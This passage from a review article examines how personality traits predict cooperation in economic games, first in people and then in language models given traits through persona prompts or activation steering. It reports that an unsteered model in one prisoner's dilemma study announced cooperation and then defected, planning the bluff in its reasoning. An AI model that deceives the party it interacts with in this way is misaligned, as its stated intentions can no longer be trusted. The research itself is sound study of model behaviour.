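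A larger comparison, in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, is consistent with the pooled studies. Kun Zhao, Eamonn Ferguson and Luke Smillie ran the same set of games twice with people recruited online, once with imaginary dollars and once with points worth ten cents each. The set included the ordinary dictator game, in which players divided ten dollars or points, and the generosity game, in which they always received five and chose anything from zero to ten for their partner. In the generosity game, giving more did not reduce the player's own amount. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with the amount given.

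| Trait and game | Imaginary money (304 people) | Real money (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (Big Five), dictator game | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five), generosity game | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Honesty-humility, dictator game | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Honesty-humility, generosity game | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO), dictator game | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO), generosity game | 0.17 | 0.04 |

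Across three versions of the dictator game, people gave an average of 4.7 out of ten when the money was imaginary and about 3.4 when it was real. The correlation between Big Five agreeableness and giving stayed the same, so real money lowered gifts from more and less agreeable people alike.

The cost of giving mattered much more, at least for honesty-humility. People who scored high on it gave more than others when giving reduced their own payoff, but not when giving was free. The same people played both games, and the difference was significant in both samples. This is some of the best evidence that a trait can predict behavior in one situation and not in another. It also fits the definition of honesty-humility, since players can't exploit a partner when their own payoff is fixed. The correlations for Big Five agreeableness look similar, but the difference between the games was not significant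 in either sample. HEXACO agreeableness predicted generosity only when the money was imaginary, which makes that result doubtful.

### Agreeableness in repeated games

When people play a game repeatedly, the situation changes as they learn how others behave. John Kagel and Peter McGee studied this in 2014 with a prisoner's dilemma that the same pairs played for money over a fixed number of rounds. Schroeder and colleagues report that more agreeable players in this study were more likely to cooperate in the first round, but not in later rounds.

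Schroeder and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a public goods game with 184 people, most of them students. In each round, players received 20 tokens, and every token they contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of their group. After ten rounds, the game continued for ten more in which players could also pay one token to take three away from somebody else. They mostly used this to punish people who contributed little.

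Agreeable players again gave more in the first round, and the difference again shrank in later rounds. The effect was small. A player one standard deviation above average in agreeableness gave about 0.7 tokens more than an average player in the first round and 0.2 tokens more in later rounds, and the later difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the effect is larger in the first round is also weak, since the confidence interval for the extra amount runs from 0.01 to 0.88 tokens. The rest of the group's contributions mattered far more. For each extra token the others gave on average in one round, a player gave about half a token more in the next.

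Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agreeable people want to cooperate but hold back once they see that others will exploit them. When the rules changed in round 11, agreeable players started generously again, even though they were still in the same groups. If this explanation is right, agreeableness mainly affects how people treat a partner they know nothing about, and after a few rounds they respond mainly to how the partner has behaved.

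The economist Eugenio Proto and his co-authors report something similar from repeated games. They formed groups that differed in one characteristic but were otherwise very similar. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had significant but temporary effects on cooperation. Intelligence had a large and lasting effect, especially where players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss. This is plausible because even a selfish player who thinks ahead has reason to cooperate in a long game.

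Schroeder and colleagues expected the chance to punish, introduced in the second half of the experiment, to change the effects of extraversion and neuroticism in particular. They assumed that extraverts are especially sensitive to rewards and people high in neuroticism to punishments, so extraverts would free-ride until it was no longer profitable, and people high in neuroticism would cooperate more once they faced fines. If strong situations like this one simply suppressed personality, all the trait effects should have shrunk instead.

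The prediction about extraverts was roughly right. Without punishment, a player one standard deviation above the average in extraversion gave about half a token less than an average player. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that extraverts gave more than introverts once punishment was possible, but the coefficients in their model imply only that the gap shrank to about 0.15 tokens. It is safer to conclude that punishment removed most of the extraverts' free-riding. Everyone also played the version without punishment first, so experience could explain some of the change. The prediction about neuroticism failed, because people high in neuroticism gave less both with and without punishment.

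### Direct tests of the affordance framework

Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested the idea of affordances on new data from Germany. Participants filled in questionnaires on 21 narrow traits and weeks later played one role in one of four games for real money. Popov and Thielmann left out the Big Five and HEXACO traits because broad traits are likely to be relevant to several affordances. They sorted the narrow traits into four classes, one for each affordance, and used a statistical model to extract what the questionnaire items in each class have in common. For example, altruism, compassion and empathy share a concern for others regardless of how those others behave.

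The spite game is like the ultimatum game, except that a player who rejects an offer still gets the amount offered, and only the proposer gets nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, four people each choose whether to volunteer. Volunteers get €2 and the others get €4, but if nobody volunteers, all four get nothing. Popov and Thielmann made two predictions for each class of traits.

| What the traits share | Where it should matter | Variation in behaviour explained | Significant |
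|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others whatever they do | Trust game, first player | 1.7% | Yes |
| Concern for others whatever they do | Public goods game | 0.7% | No |
| Concern that depends on how others act | Trust game, second player | 0.4% | Yes |
| Concern that depends on how others act | Spite game, second player | 0.8% | No |
| Self-regulation | Spite game, first player | 0.2% | No |
| Self-regulation | Volunteer's dilemma | 1.1% | No |
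| Belief that others are kind | Trust game, first player | 1.5% | Yes |
| Belief that others are kind | Public goods game | 1.8% | Yes |

Four of the eight predictions came true, and none of the effects reached the 2.5 per cent threshold that Popov and Thielmann had set for a meaningful effect. They also found three effects they had not predicted. For instance, concern that depends on how others act predicted the first player's transfers in the trust game, although that player has nothing to react to yet.

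The framework also implies that each class of traits predicts behaviour better in its own games than in the others. Almost none of these comparisons was significant. But each role had only about 400 players, so two correlations had to differ by at least 0.17 for the test to detect the difference. Few correlations in this field are even that large, so the test had little chance of finding the predicted pattern. The result doesn't support the framework, but it is at most weak evidence against it.

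*Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet, 2019) provides less favourable evidence. It tested whether honesty-humility predicts prosocial behaviour more strongly when people's interests conflict or when one person has power over the other, since both make it easier to exploit somebody. The research used paid games and two large studies in which people reported on situations from their everyday lives. The link between honesty-humility and prosocial behaviour was inconsistent, and it did not depend on the actual or perceived level of conflict or power.

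People's view of the situation did predict their behaviour. Columbus and Molho (2021), in *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour*, estimate that these views explain 25 to 50 per cent of the variation in behaviour between different games. They also describe an experiment in which changing how much conflict people saw in a game changed how they acted.

The meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues found that traits like honesty-humility predicted behaviour better when interests conflicted more. Columbus and Molho contrast this with the failure to find such an effect for honesty-humility. The meta-analysis has many more participants, but it mostly compares different studies, which also differ in their participants and questionnaires. The comparison of costly and free giving is less affected by small samples and by differences between studies, and it supports the view that honesty-humility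 matters when people can gain by being selfish.

Changing only a game's payoffs may not change how traits affect cooperation. Haesevoets and colleagues gave the same people a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and varied the size of the payoffs, how equal they were, and how sharply the players' interests conflicted. They measured traits such as trust, greed and the weight people give to others' outcomes, but not the Big Five. Payoffs and traits affected cooperation about equally, and neither changed the effect of the other. People were also fairly consistent across the variants, much more so than across different games. Traits may therefore have much the same effect in any prisoner's dilemma but a different effect in another game, such as a dictator game.

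### Politeness and compassion

Big Five agreeableness combines two narrower traits, politeness and compassion. Politeness is the tendency to respect others and hold back aggressive or exploitative impulses. Compassion is emotional concern for others. The two correlate at about 0.5, so many people are high in one but not especially high in the other.

Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, asked whether politeness and compassion lead to different acts. All 340 participants played the dictator game. Then they watched someone else divide money with a powerless partner and could spend up to five points of their own in response. Half could use the points to reduce the divider's payoff, and the other half to compensate the partner.

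| Decision | Politeness | Compassion | Honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in the dictator game | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Paying to compensate a victim | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Paying to punish an offender | −0.01 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Zhao and colleagues found that compassion no longer predicted giving in the dictator game once they controlled for politeness, and that politeness no longer predicted compensating victims once they controlled for compassion. Neither trait significantly predicted punishment. Zhao and colleagues interpret giving in the dictator game as following a rule about fair shares, which is a matter of manners, and think compensation requires caring about the victim.

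The result for compassion is more convincing, although it comes from only 170 people. The correlation between compassion and compensation was 0.32 when the victim had received nothing, and 0.12 when the victim had received an equal share and needed no help. This suggests that compassion matters more when someone needs help, but a formal test did not show that its effect depended on how unfair the division was.

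The result for politeness is less certain. In the same researchers' earlier experiments with real and imaginary money, politeness and compassion predicted giving in the dictator game about equally well, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.19. Honesty-humility predicts giving in this game at least as well as either, and it overlaps more with politeness than with compassion.

Two people with the same agreeableness score can differ in whether they share fairly or help a stranger whom someone else has cheated, which complicates any general claim about agreeableness. The questionnaire average doesn't capture that difference, and neither does a prompt that simply tells a language model to be agreeable.

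### What a faithful copy would have to show

If a language model reproduced human personality, its traits would make little difference to any single choice. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma where half of all players cooperate, a correlation of 0.05 between agreeableness and cooperation means that cooperation rises by about 2.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of agreeableness. Experimenters often move a model from the lowest possible score to the highest, a range of about 5.5 standard deviations in people. Extending the human trend across that range gives a rise of only about 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough because few people score near either end. Even so, a model that switched from almost never cooperating to almost always cooperating would not resemble people.

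The effect of a trait should also change with the situation. In a repeated game, an agreeable model should differ from a disagreeable one mainly in its opening move, and both should then respond to what the other player does. A model with high honesty-humility should give away more than other models when giving lowers its own payoff, but no more when it doesn't. Raising a model's compassion should help victims of unfair treatment more than it helps the partner in a dictator game.

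Some of these patterns are better tests of a model than others. Traits have consistently small effects on people's single choices, so a very large effect in a model is a clear mismatch. What traits predict changed with the cost of giving in two samples, and the influence of agreeableness faded in several repeated games, though the effects were small. The evidence that compassion plays a separate role comes mainly from one experiment, so a model that failed to reproduce it might still match human behaviour.

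## Persona prompts in the prisoner's dilemma

Sakai and colleagues tested whether Big Five traits change how a language model plays the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 first answered the 44-item questionnaire. They then played repeated games with no personality information in the prompt, and again with their own scores in it. Finally, the researchers set one score at a time to 1 or 5 and kept the others unchanged.

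### Playing with their own scores

The table gives each model's average over 20 runs of the questionnaire, next to the averages for people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

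The three models have similar profiles, and all their scores except those for extraversion are on the socially desirable side of the human average. Sakai and colleagues suggest that this bias may come from the models' training data.

Each model then played 100 ten-round games against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt listed the payoffs and the number of rounds, labelled the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and included an instruction to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Before every move, the model received the full history of the game.

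When the prompt included no personality, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often, even with the opponent that always defects and the random one. GPT-4o cooperated less with both. GPT-5 cooperated even less with the random opponent, and it often defected in the last round against the three opponents that start by cooperating.

Adding the models' own scores raised cooperation or left it about the same. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the always-defecting and random opponents, and so earned fewer points. GPT-5 hardly changed its play against the always-defecting opponent and cooperated only a little more with the random one. Against the other three, its cooperation rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. It almost stopped defecting in the last round, and so earned up to two points fewer per game.

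Sakai and colleagues link GPT-5's last-round defections to its ability to reason. As evidence that reasoning models act more selfishly, they cite *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), in which Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in several cooperation games. But Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "minimal", which makes this explanation unlikely. Their results also may not hold for GPT-5 at higher reasoning effort, because a model that works through the payoffs might give less weight to a personality profile.

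### Setting one trait to 1 or 5

Agreeableness had by far the largest effect in all three models.

| Model | Agreeableness at 1 | Agreeableness at 5 | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Less cooperation with every opponent | About the same as in the other conditions | Low extraversion slightly reduced cooperation with the always-defecting and random opponents |
| GPT-4o | 0% cooperation with every opponent | Its highest cooperation with the always-defecting and random opponents, and its lowest average score | Little effect |
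| GPT-5 | 0% cooperation with every opponent | More cooperation with every opponent, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with the always-defecting and random ones | Little effect |

With agreeableness at its lowest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 500 games, or 5,000 rounds, and defected in every round. When the prompt gave GPT-5's real agreeableness score of 4.27, it cooperated almost all the time with three of the opponents. Changing that one score therefore lowered its cooperation rate with those opponents from nearly 100% to zero, whereas the trend in people would imply a difference of roughly 14 percentage points between the lowest and highest agreeableness scores.

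Defecting every time also serves a player's own interests poorly. It earns less than half as much as steady cooperation against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. A selfish player who thought ahead would cooperate with both until the last round, as GPT-5 often did when it had no personality in its prompt. Constant defection makes more sense for a player who wants to beat the opponent, since it wins 14 to 9 against tit-for-tat, while cooperation ends in a 30–30 draw. The low-agreeableness prompt calls the model "highly competitive", which may be why it played this way.

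### What exploitation costs

Sakai and colleagues conclude that high agreeableness makes models easier to exploit, and that newer models resist exploitation better. Each time a model cooperates with the always-defecting opponent, it gets 0 points instead of 1 and the opponent gets 5 instead of 1. When it cooperates with the random opponent, it gets on average 1.5 points fewer than if it had defected, and the opponent gets 3.5 more. Whoever the agent represents bears these small losses and gets nothing in return.

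Average scores also depend heavily on the choice of opponents. Over one game with each of these five, a player who always cooperates earns a total of 105 points, and a player who always defects earns 118. With only tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the totals would be 60 and 28. So it isn't surprising that the most agreeable version of GPT-4o had the lowest average score, and the result doesn't mean that agreeable agents generally score lower. A player who knew each opponent's rule could earn 154 by defecting against the first three and cooperating with the other two until the last round.

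*FAIRGAME* (2025) describes repeated prisoner's dilemmas between agents whose prompts called them either "cooperative" or "selfish". When the two kinds played each other, the selfish agents exploited the cooperative ones, which received higher penalties.

The evidence that newer models are harder to exploit is weaker, because it comes from three models by one company, and they differ in much more than their release dates. Still, GPT-5 notably limited its cooperation with opponents that gave it little in return, even though its prompt called it "highly cooperative and trusting".

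### The circularity objection

For each score in the prompts, Sakai and colleagues added a sentence explaining what it means. The sentences for agreeableness come close to naming the moves in the game.

| Agreeableness score | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 | Very competitive, distrustful and quick to confront others, "strongly prioritizing self-interest" |
| 1.5–2.5 | Competitive and skeptical, generally putting self-interest first |
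| 2.5–3.5 | A reasonable balance of cooperation and self-advocacy |
| 3.5–4.5 | "Generally cooperative and trusting" |
| 4.5–5.0 | "Highly cooperative and trusting" |

A model given the first sentence and asked to choose between "Cooperate" and "Defect" can defect just by following the prompt, without having a personality. On this reading, the experiment shows that the model does roughly what its prompt describes, and the word "agreeableness" plays no part.

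The objection also explains why the other traits had so little effect. The sentences describing them are about quiet evenings, planning, worry and new ideas, and none mentions cooperation or self-interest. Anyone who read the ten extreme descriptions without knowing any psychology would probably guess that agreeableness affects cooperation most. The ranking of the traits is therefore weak evidence that the models reproduce the human pattern.

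All three models scored between 4.24 and 4.27 on agreeableness, so their own profiles described them as "generally cooperative and trusting". That phrase, rather than information about a trait, may be why they cooperated more with a personality than without one.

The wording helps explain why lowering agreeableness had a much larger effect than raising it. Raising the score from about 4.25 to 5 mainly changes "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 replaces the description with its opposite. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found the same asymmetry in models whose prompts described them with adjectives such as "kind" or "harsh". It attributes the asymmetry to developers already training models to be cooperative, so that asking for more agreeableness changes little and asking for less goes against that training. Both explanations could be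 right.

A common problem with persona prompts is that they ask for cooperation directly. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave models personalities from the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types, and some of its prompts tell the model to "value harmony and cooperation" before it makes decisions in a game.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, raises this objection to his own prompts. He told models either that they were "warm, cooperative" and valued group harmony, or that they were skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. In one experiment, a scripted partner asked the model for a favour that would leave it worse off, sometimes after doing it a favour. The agreeable version agreed every time and the disagreeable version almost never did, whether or not the partner had helped. Bose concludes that such an experiment measures the persona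 and provides no evidence about reciprocity. He attributes his results to the particular sentences in the prompts, not to agreeableness as a trait.

### Replies to the objection

Even at the highest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated less with the always-defecting opponent than with tit-for-tat, which suggests that the prompt did not simply dictate their moves. But the models also adapted to their opponents with no personality in the prompt, so this difference may come from their ordinary play rather than from the trait. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not adapt at all.

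Agreeableness can still predict cooperation when the prompt gives only a trait score. In one simulated population of agents with assigned trait scores, *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between agreeableness and cooperation. A score-only prompt leaves out the sentence that gives away the expected behavior, but the model can still use what it has learned about psychology. Its training data probably includes many texts that describe agreeable people as cooperative, and the standard questionnaire includes an item about liking to cooperate. A score-only prompt can therefore show that a model has learned this link and acts on it, but not that the model has a disposition of its own.

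Persona sentences can also change choices that they don't describe. Bose asked a model to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and described the outcomes as either gains or losses. When told that this was a study of framing, the model without a persona chose the sure outcome 62 percentage points more often for gains than for losses, as people tend to. With the disagreeable persona, it chose the sure outcome 32 points less often for gains than for losses, although nothing in the persona was about gambling. The model may have extended "skeptical" and "independent-minded" into a general habit of going against the expected answer. That would go beyond following the literal wording, but it isn't obviously agreeableness either.

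Plainly worded instructions also don't always have extreme effects. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models played trust games with a prompt that made them selfish, unselfish or neither. As a selfish first player, ChatGPT-4 still sent 23 per cent of its money in a single game and 35 per cent in a repeated one. A selfish player can have good reasons to send money when the partner may return more, so "selfish" doesn't imply one particular choice in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the word matches the move called "Defect" much more obviously.

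### The same persona in a different layout

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, provide evidence that a persona's wording alone does not determine how a model plays. They used the same ten-round game and payoffs as Sakai and colleagues and four of the same five opponents, leaving out grim trigger. They also had each model play a copy of itself. Every model got the same strategic persona, with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in the other player's behaviour. They varied only the persona's format, presenting it as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

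Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The table below shows how switching from the paragraph to the list affected all four models. The last column gives the average absolute change across the four fixed opponents.

| Model | Two copies of the model | Fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Fell by 75.2 points | 27.1 points |
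| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fell by 77.7 points | 31.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fell by 35.7 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Fell by 1.3 points | 10.1 points |

The three versions differ slightly in wording. The list and the table both include the instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", while the paragraph mentions staying competitive only in passing. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with the paragraph. It might explain Gemini's, since Gemini cooperated less with both the list and the table than with the paragraph.

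The larger effects between two copies make sense in a repeated game. If both are slightly more inclined to defect, one soon does, the other defects in response, and cooperation breaks down. But interaction between copies can also hide a difference. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the table changed its cooperation with fixed opponents by 58.9 points on average and its cooperation with a copy of itself by only 1.2.

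These results weaken the simplest version of the circularity objection, because a persona that told GPT-5.2 to look for ways to exploit its partner led to near-total cooperation in one layout. However, the persona also mentioned "long-term payoff", and cooperating is a good way to maximise that against a similar player. The results also make any single estimate of a persona's effect less trustworthy. Sakai and colleagues used the same layout for every score, so layout cannot explain the difference between low and high agreeableness, but the size of that difference might change a good deal in another layout. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper on these experiments by the same team, argues that researchers should check for such sensitivity before drawing conclusions about social behaviour.

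### Life stories in a split-or-steal game

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) used short life stories instead of trait scores. Their 20 characters include a psychology student who forgives easily, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and an unemployed man in debt. They put each story into the prompts of four small open models: Ministral 3 (3b), Phi-4 (14b), Gemma 3 (12b) and Gemma 4 (e4b).

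The models played against a "virtual human", a character run by GPT-4.1 mini with a fixed prompt. In each round, both players said something in European Portuguese and then chose at the same time to split or steal. The game used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each character played one 15-round session with each model at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). There were 160 sessions and 2,400 rounds in total.

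Both players split in about 74 per cent of the rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they were given. The two Gemma models varied more.

Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to rate the characters on the Big Five and then sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Characters | Main trait | Result |
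|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 5 | High agreeableness | Among the most cooperative, with little exploitation |
| Principled | 3 | High conscientiousness | Among the most cooperative, with little exploitation |
| Reactive | 5 | High neuroticism | Mostly cooperative, with somewhat more exploitation |
| Self-interested | 5 | Low agreeableness | Mostly cooperative, but with more stealing on both sides |
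| Analytical | 2 | High openness | Fewest mutual splits and frequent exploitation of the virtual human |

Agreeable characters cooperated more than self-interested ones, which fits the results of Sakai and colleagues. But even the self-interested characters split in most rounds, though some of their stories describe selfishness about as plainly as the prompts that made GPT-5 defect every time. The least cooperative group had moderate agreeableness and high openness, although openness goes with slightly more prosocial behaviour in people. This group had only two characters, a detached thinker and a gambler who prefers high rewards to safety, so the result probably reflects their stories and not openness itself.

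Several differences could explain why the effects were much weaker than in the GPT experiments. The players talked before each choice, and the virtual human usually cooperated. Only some of the stories mentioned how the character weighs their own interests against other people's, whereas every personality prompt in the GPT experiments did. The models were also small, and two of them cooperated almost regardless of their prompts.

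The design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Every session had a character, so there is no baseline for how the models would have played without one. The virtual human had no set strategy, so its choices may have varied with what each character said. Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its turn in the conversation, which gave the virtual human advance notice.

### Personas in other games

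Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, came closer to separating a persona from the move it is meant to predict. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, in a centipede game. Two players take turns choosing either to pass or to take 75 per cent of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player the rest. The pot grows with each pass, for up to six turns. Passing is cooperative, but it lets the other player take the larger share. The prompt called the moves X and Y.

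The personas described social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes, rather than a Big Five trait. Each prompt listed six earlier choices that real participants had made about dividing points between themselves and someone else. Across the eight models, a more prosocial profile made taking the pot less likely at almost every step.

The exception was a version of the game in which both players got nothing if the last player passed. At that step, more prosocial profiles made the models slightly more likely to take, which left the other player with a quarter of the pot. If the models had simply matched "prosocial" with passing, these profiles would have made them more likely to pass. The difference was small, because all profiles led to taking more than 80 per cent of the time, but it suggests that the effect on the other player had some influence on the models'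 choices.

The prompts were still partly circular, because besides the six choices they gave the resulting score and a label for the person's orientation, and told the model that it "must act accordingly". The personas could also work when a model understood the game poorly. GPT-5.4 Mini answered fewer than 23 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, yet with personas it came closest of all the models to human behaviour in the version that ended with an equal split.

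*Interpolative Decoding* (2025) tested HEXACO traits in a single-round dictator game. It used a pair of prompts describing the extremes of each trait and varied the trait's strength between them. Models gave more as honesty-humility and agreeableness rose, and honesty-humility had the stronger effect, as it does in people. This is better evidence that traits rank the same way in models as in people than the finding that agreeableness has a stronger effect than extraversion, because honesty-humility and agreeableness both concern how somebody treats others. But honesty-humility is defined as not taking advantage of people, so its description is still closer than that of agreeableness to the decision in a dictator game.

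### Prompts that would separate the two readings

A model given a personality trait in its prompt might follow the prompt's wording, or it might work out how a person with that trait would play the game. These possibilities predict different behavior under some changes to the prompt or the game.

| Change | If the model follows the wording | If it works out what such a person would do |
|---|---|---|
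| Describe agreeable habits from elsewhere in life, such as forgiving a friend who arrives late, without mentioning cooperation or self-interest | Little change in cooperation | Cooperation still rises |
| Give the sentence about self-interest on its own, without a trait name, a score or the rest of the profile | The same fall in cooperation as with the full profile | A different fall, because the rest of the profile matters too |
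| Give the moves neutral names and change which one helps the other player | The persona's effect disappears or stays with the same move | The effect moves to whichever choice now helps |

Bose had planned a version of the first test but not yet run it. The last resembles what happened at the final step of the centipede game. Neutral names for the moves matter because models can respond to the names themselves. Ye and colleagues found that calling the moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 by 19 points, although the payoffs were the same.

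A neutral persona, such as a name without any traits or a profile with every score at 3, would also help, because having any persona can change what a model does. When Bose asked a model to divide points between two groups of people, in one condition it refused 23.8 per cent of the time without a persona but about 2 per cent with either the agreeable or the disagreeable one. Sakai and colleagues compared no profile with a profile that called the model cooperative, so they can't tell how much of the increase in cooperation came from the trait and how much from having a profile.

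## Changing traits inside the model instead of in the prompt

A persona prompt remains in the model's context while it plays, and its wording can reveal the expected move. With activation steering, the model plays with an ordinary prompt instead. Researchers work out beforehand how a trait changes the model's activations, then make the same change directly during play.

### How to make a trait direction

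A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every word or piece of a word. To find a direction for agreeableness, researchers run the model on two sets of texts, one agreeable and one disagreeable, and record the activations at a particular layer. In the simplest version, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation on high-trait texts) − (average activation on low-trait texts)

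During the game, they add a multiple of this direction to the layer's activations:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's activation without steering, and α is the steering strength. A positive α raises the trait and a negative α lowers it.

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (2, 5, 1) on the agreeable texts and (4, 1, 1) on the disagreeable ones. The direction is the difference, (−2, 4, 0). If the activation at some point in the game is (3, 2, 6), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 4, 6), and steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (4, 0, 6). The third number stays the same because its average is the same for both sets of texts. Later layers use the altered numbers, which changes the probability of each possible next word.

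How researchers derive the direction makes a large difference. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and used regression to find the directions that best predicted the scores. The directions worked well for detecting traits but less well for producing them. Steering along them changed which statements the model picked to describe itself, but had little visible effect on its open-ended answers. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect.

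In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) compared six kinds of direction in 14 models, using open-ended questions such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. The direction calculated as a difference between averages had the strongest effect in about 90 per cent of comparisons and beat an established personality prompt in 11 of the 14 models. *The Steerable Self* also found that adding activations worked more consistently than steering with directions trained to detect a trait. But none of these tests required the model to give something up to be kind, as a game does.

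### Steered agents in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, while it played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. For each trait, they compared the model's activations on pairs of texts that were identical except for an opening statement that the model's personality was 100% or 0% that trait. They found the main direction along which the paired activations differed, multiplied it by 3.5 to get the largest effect, and added it to the middle layers at every step. The model reasoned step by step before each move.

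The payoffs were years in prison. Each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the other served five years. The K index for these payoffs is 0.4, the same as for the standard game.

In the first set-up, the opponent always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In the second, the players also exchanged one-word messages. The opponent announced a randomly chosen move, the steered model announced its own, and the opponent could then change its move. An "altruistic" opponent played whatever move the model had announced, and a "selfish" one always defected. Ong and colleagues counted any mismatch between the model's announcement and its move as a lie.

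| What the model did | Opponent | Unsteered | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated despite constant defection | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgave (cooperated once the opponent returned to cooperating) | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliated (defected in response to a defection) | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lied | Altruistic | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lied | Selfish | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The figures are medians. Raising agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness also lowered the median defection rate against an opponent that always cooperated to zero. Raising conscientiousness reduced lying almost as much as raising agreeableness did, to 0.10 with the altruistic opponent and 0.20 with the selfish one.

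None of the opponents in the first set-up responded to what the model did, so defecting was always the best policy, and the unsteered model mostly defected. Each time a model cooperates with a constant defector, it serves two more years than if it had defected. At a cooperation rate of 0.44, that adds about nine years over ten rounds. Ong and colleagues did not include tit-for-tat as an opponent, and a more cooperative model could have served less time against it.

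They interpret the fall in lying as a gain in honesty that doesn't depend on the opponent. But a model that used to announce cooperation and then defect will stop "lying" as soon as it starts to cooperate, whether or not it has become more honest. In a sample reply, the unsteered model planned this kind of bluff. A better test of honesty would be whether a steered model that intends to defect says so.

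In the third set-up, both players were steered models. Two agreeable agents served 60 per cent fewer years in total than the baseline. A pair serves two years in a round if both cooperate, five if only one does and six if both defect, so a 60 per cent reduction means the baseline was at least five years per round and the agreeable pair served at most 2.4. The agreeable agents must therefore have both cooperated in at least about 87 per cent of rounds. But agreeable and conscientious agents did worst individually, because less cooperative partners exploited them.

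Raising agreeableness had large effects here, whereas lowering it mattered more in the GPT models that Sakai and colleagues prompted. Unlike those models, Mistral-Nemo was quick to defect from the start, so it had more room to become cooperative. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which steered two other models on 53 traits, found a similar limit. In one of them, steering towards "impolite" had one of the largest effects, but steering towards "respectful", which the model already was, had no effect.

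The result for conscientiousness does not match the human evidence, where the trait has almost no correlation with cooperation. Ong and colleagues describe conscientious people as reliable and serious about their obligations, and the steered model's reasoning was similar to that description. The model may have been reproducing a stereotype of a conscientious player.

### Blending two trait descriptions

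*Interpolative Decoding* describes a method that leaves the activations alone and changes the model's output instead. The model processes the same task under two opposite trait descriptions, and each produces a probability for every possible next word. The simpler version of the method takes a weighted average:

P(word) = λ × P_high(word) + (1 − λ) × P_low(word)

If the next word is "50" with probability 0.6 under the high description and 0.1 under the low one, then λ = 0.5 gives it a probability of 0.35. In practice, this version tended to jump from one extreme to the other. A second version, which changed more gradually, exaggerates the difference between the descriptions:

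score(word) = P_high(word) + λ × (P_high(word) − P_low(word))

The method then converts the scores back into probabilities. At λ = 0 these depend only on the high description, and at λ = −1 only on the low one.

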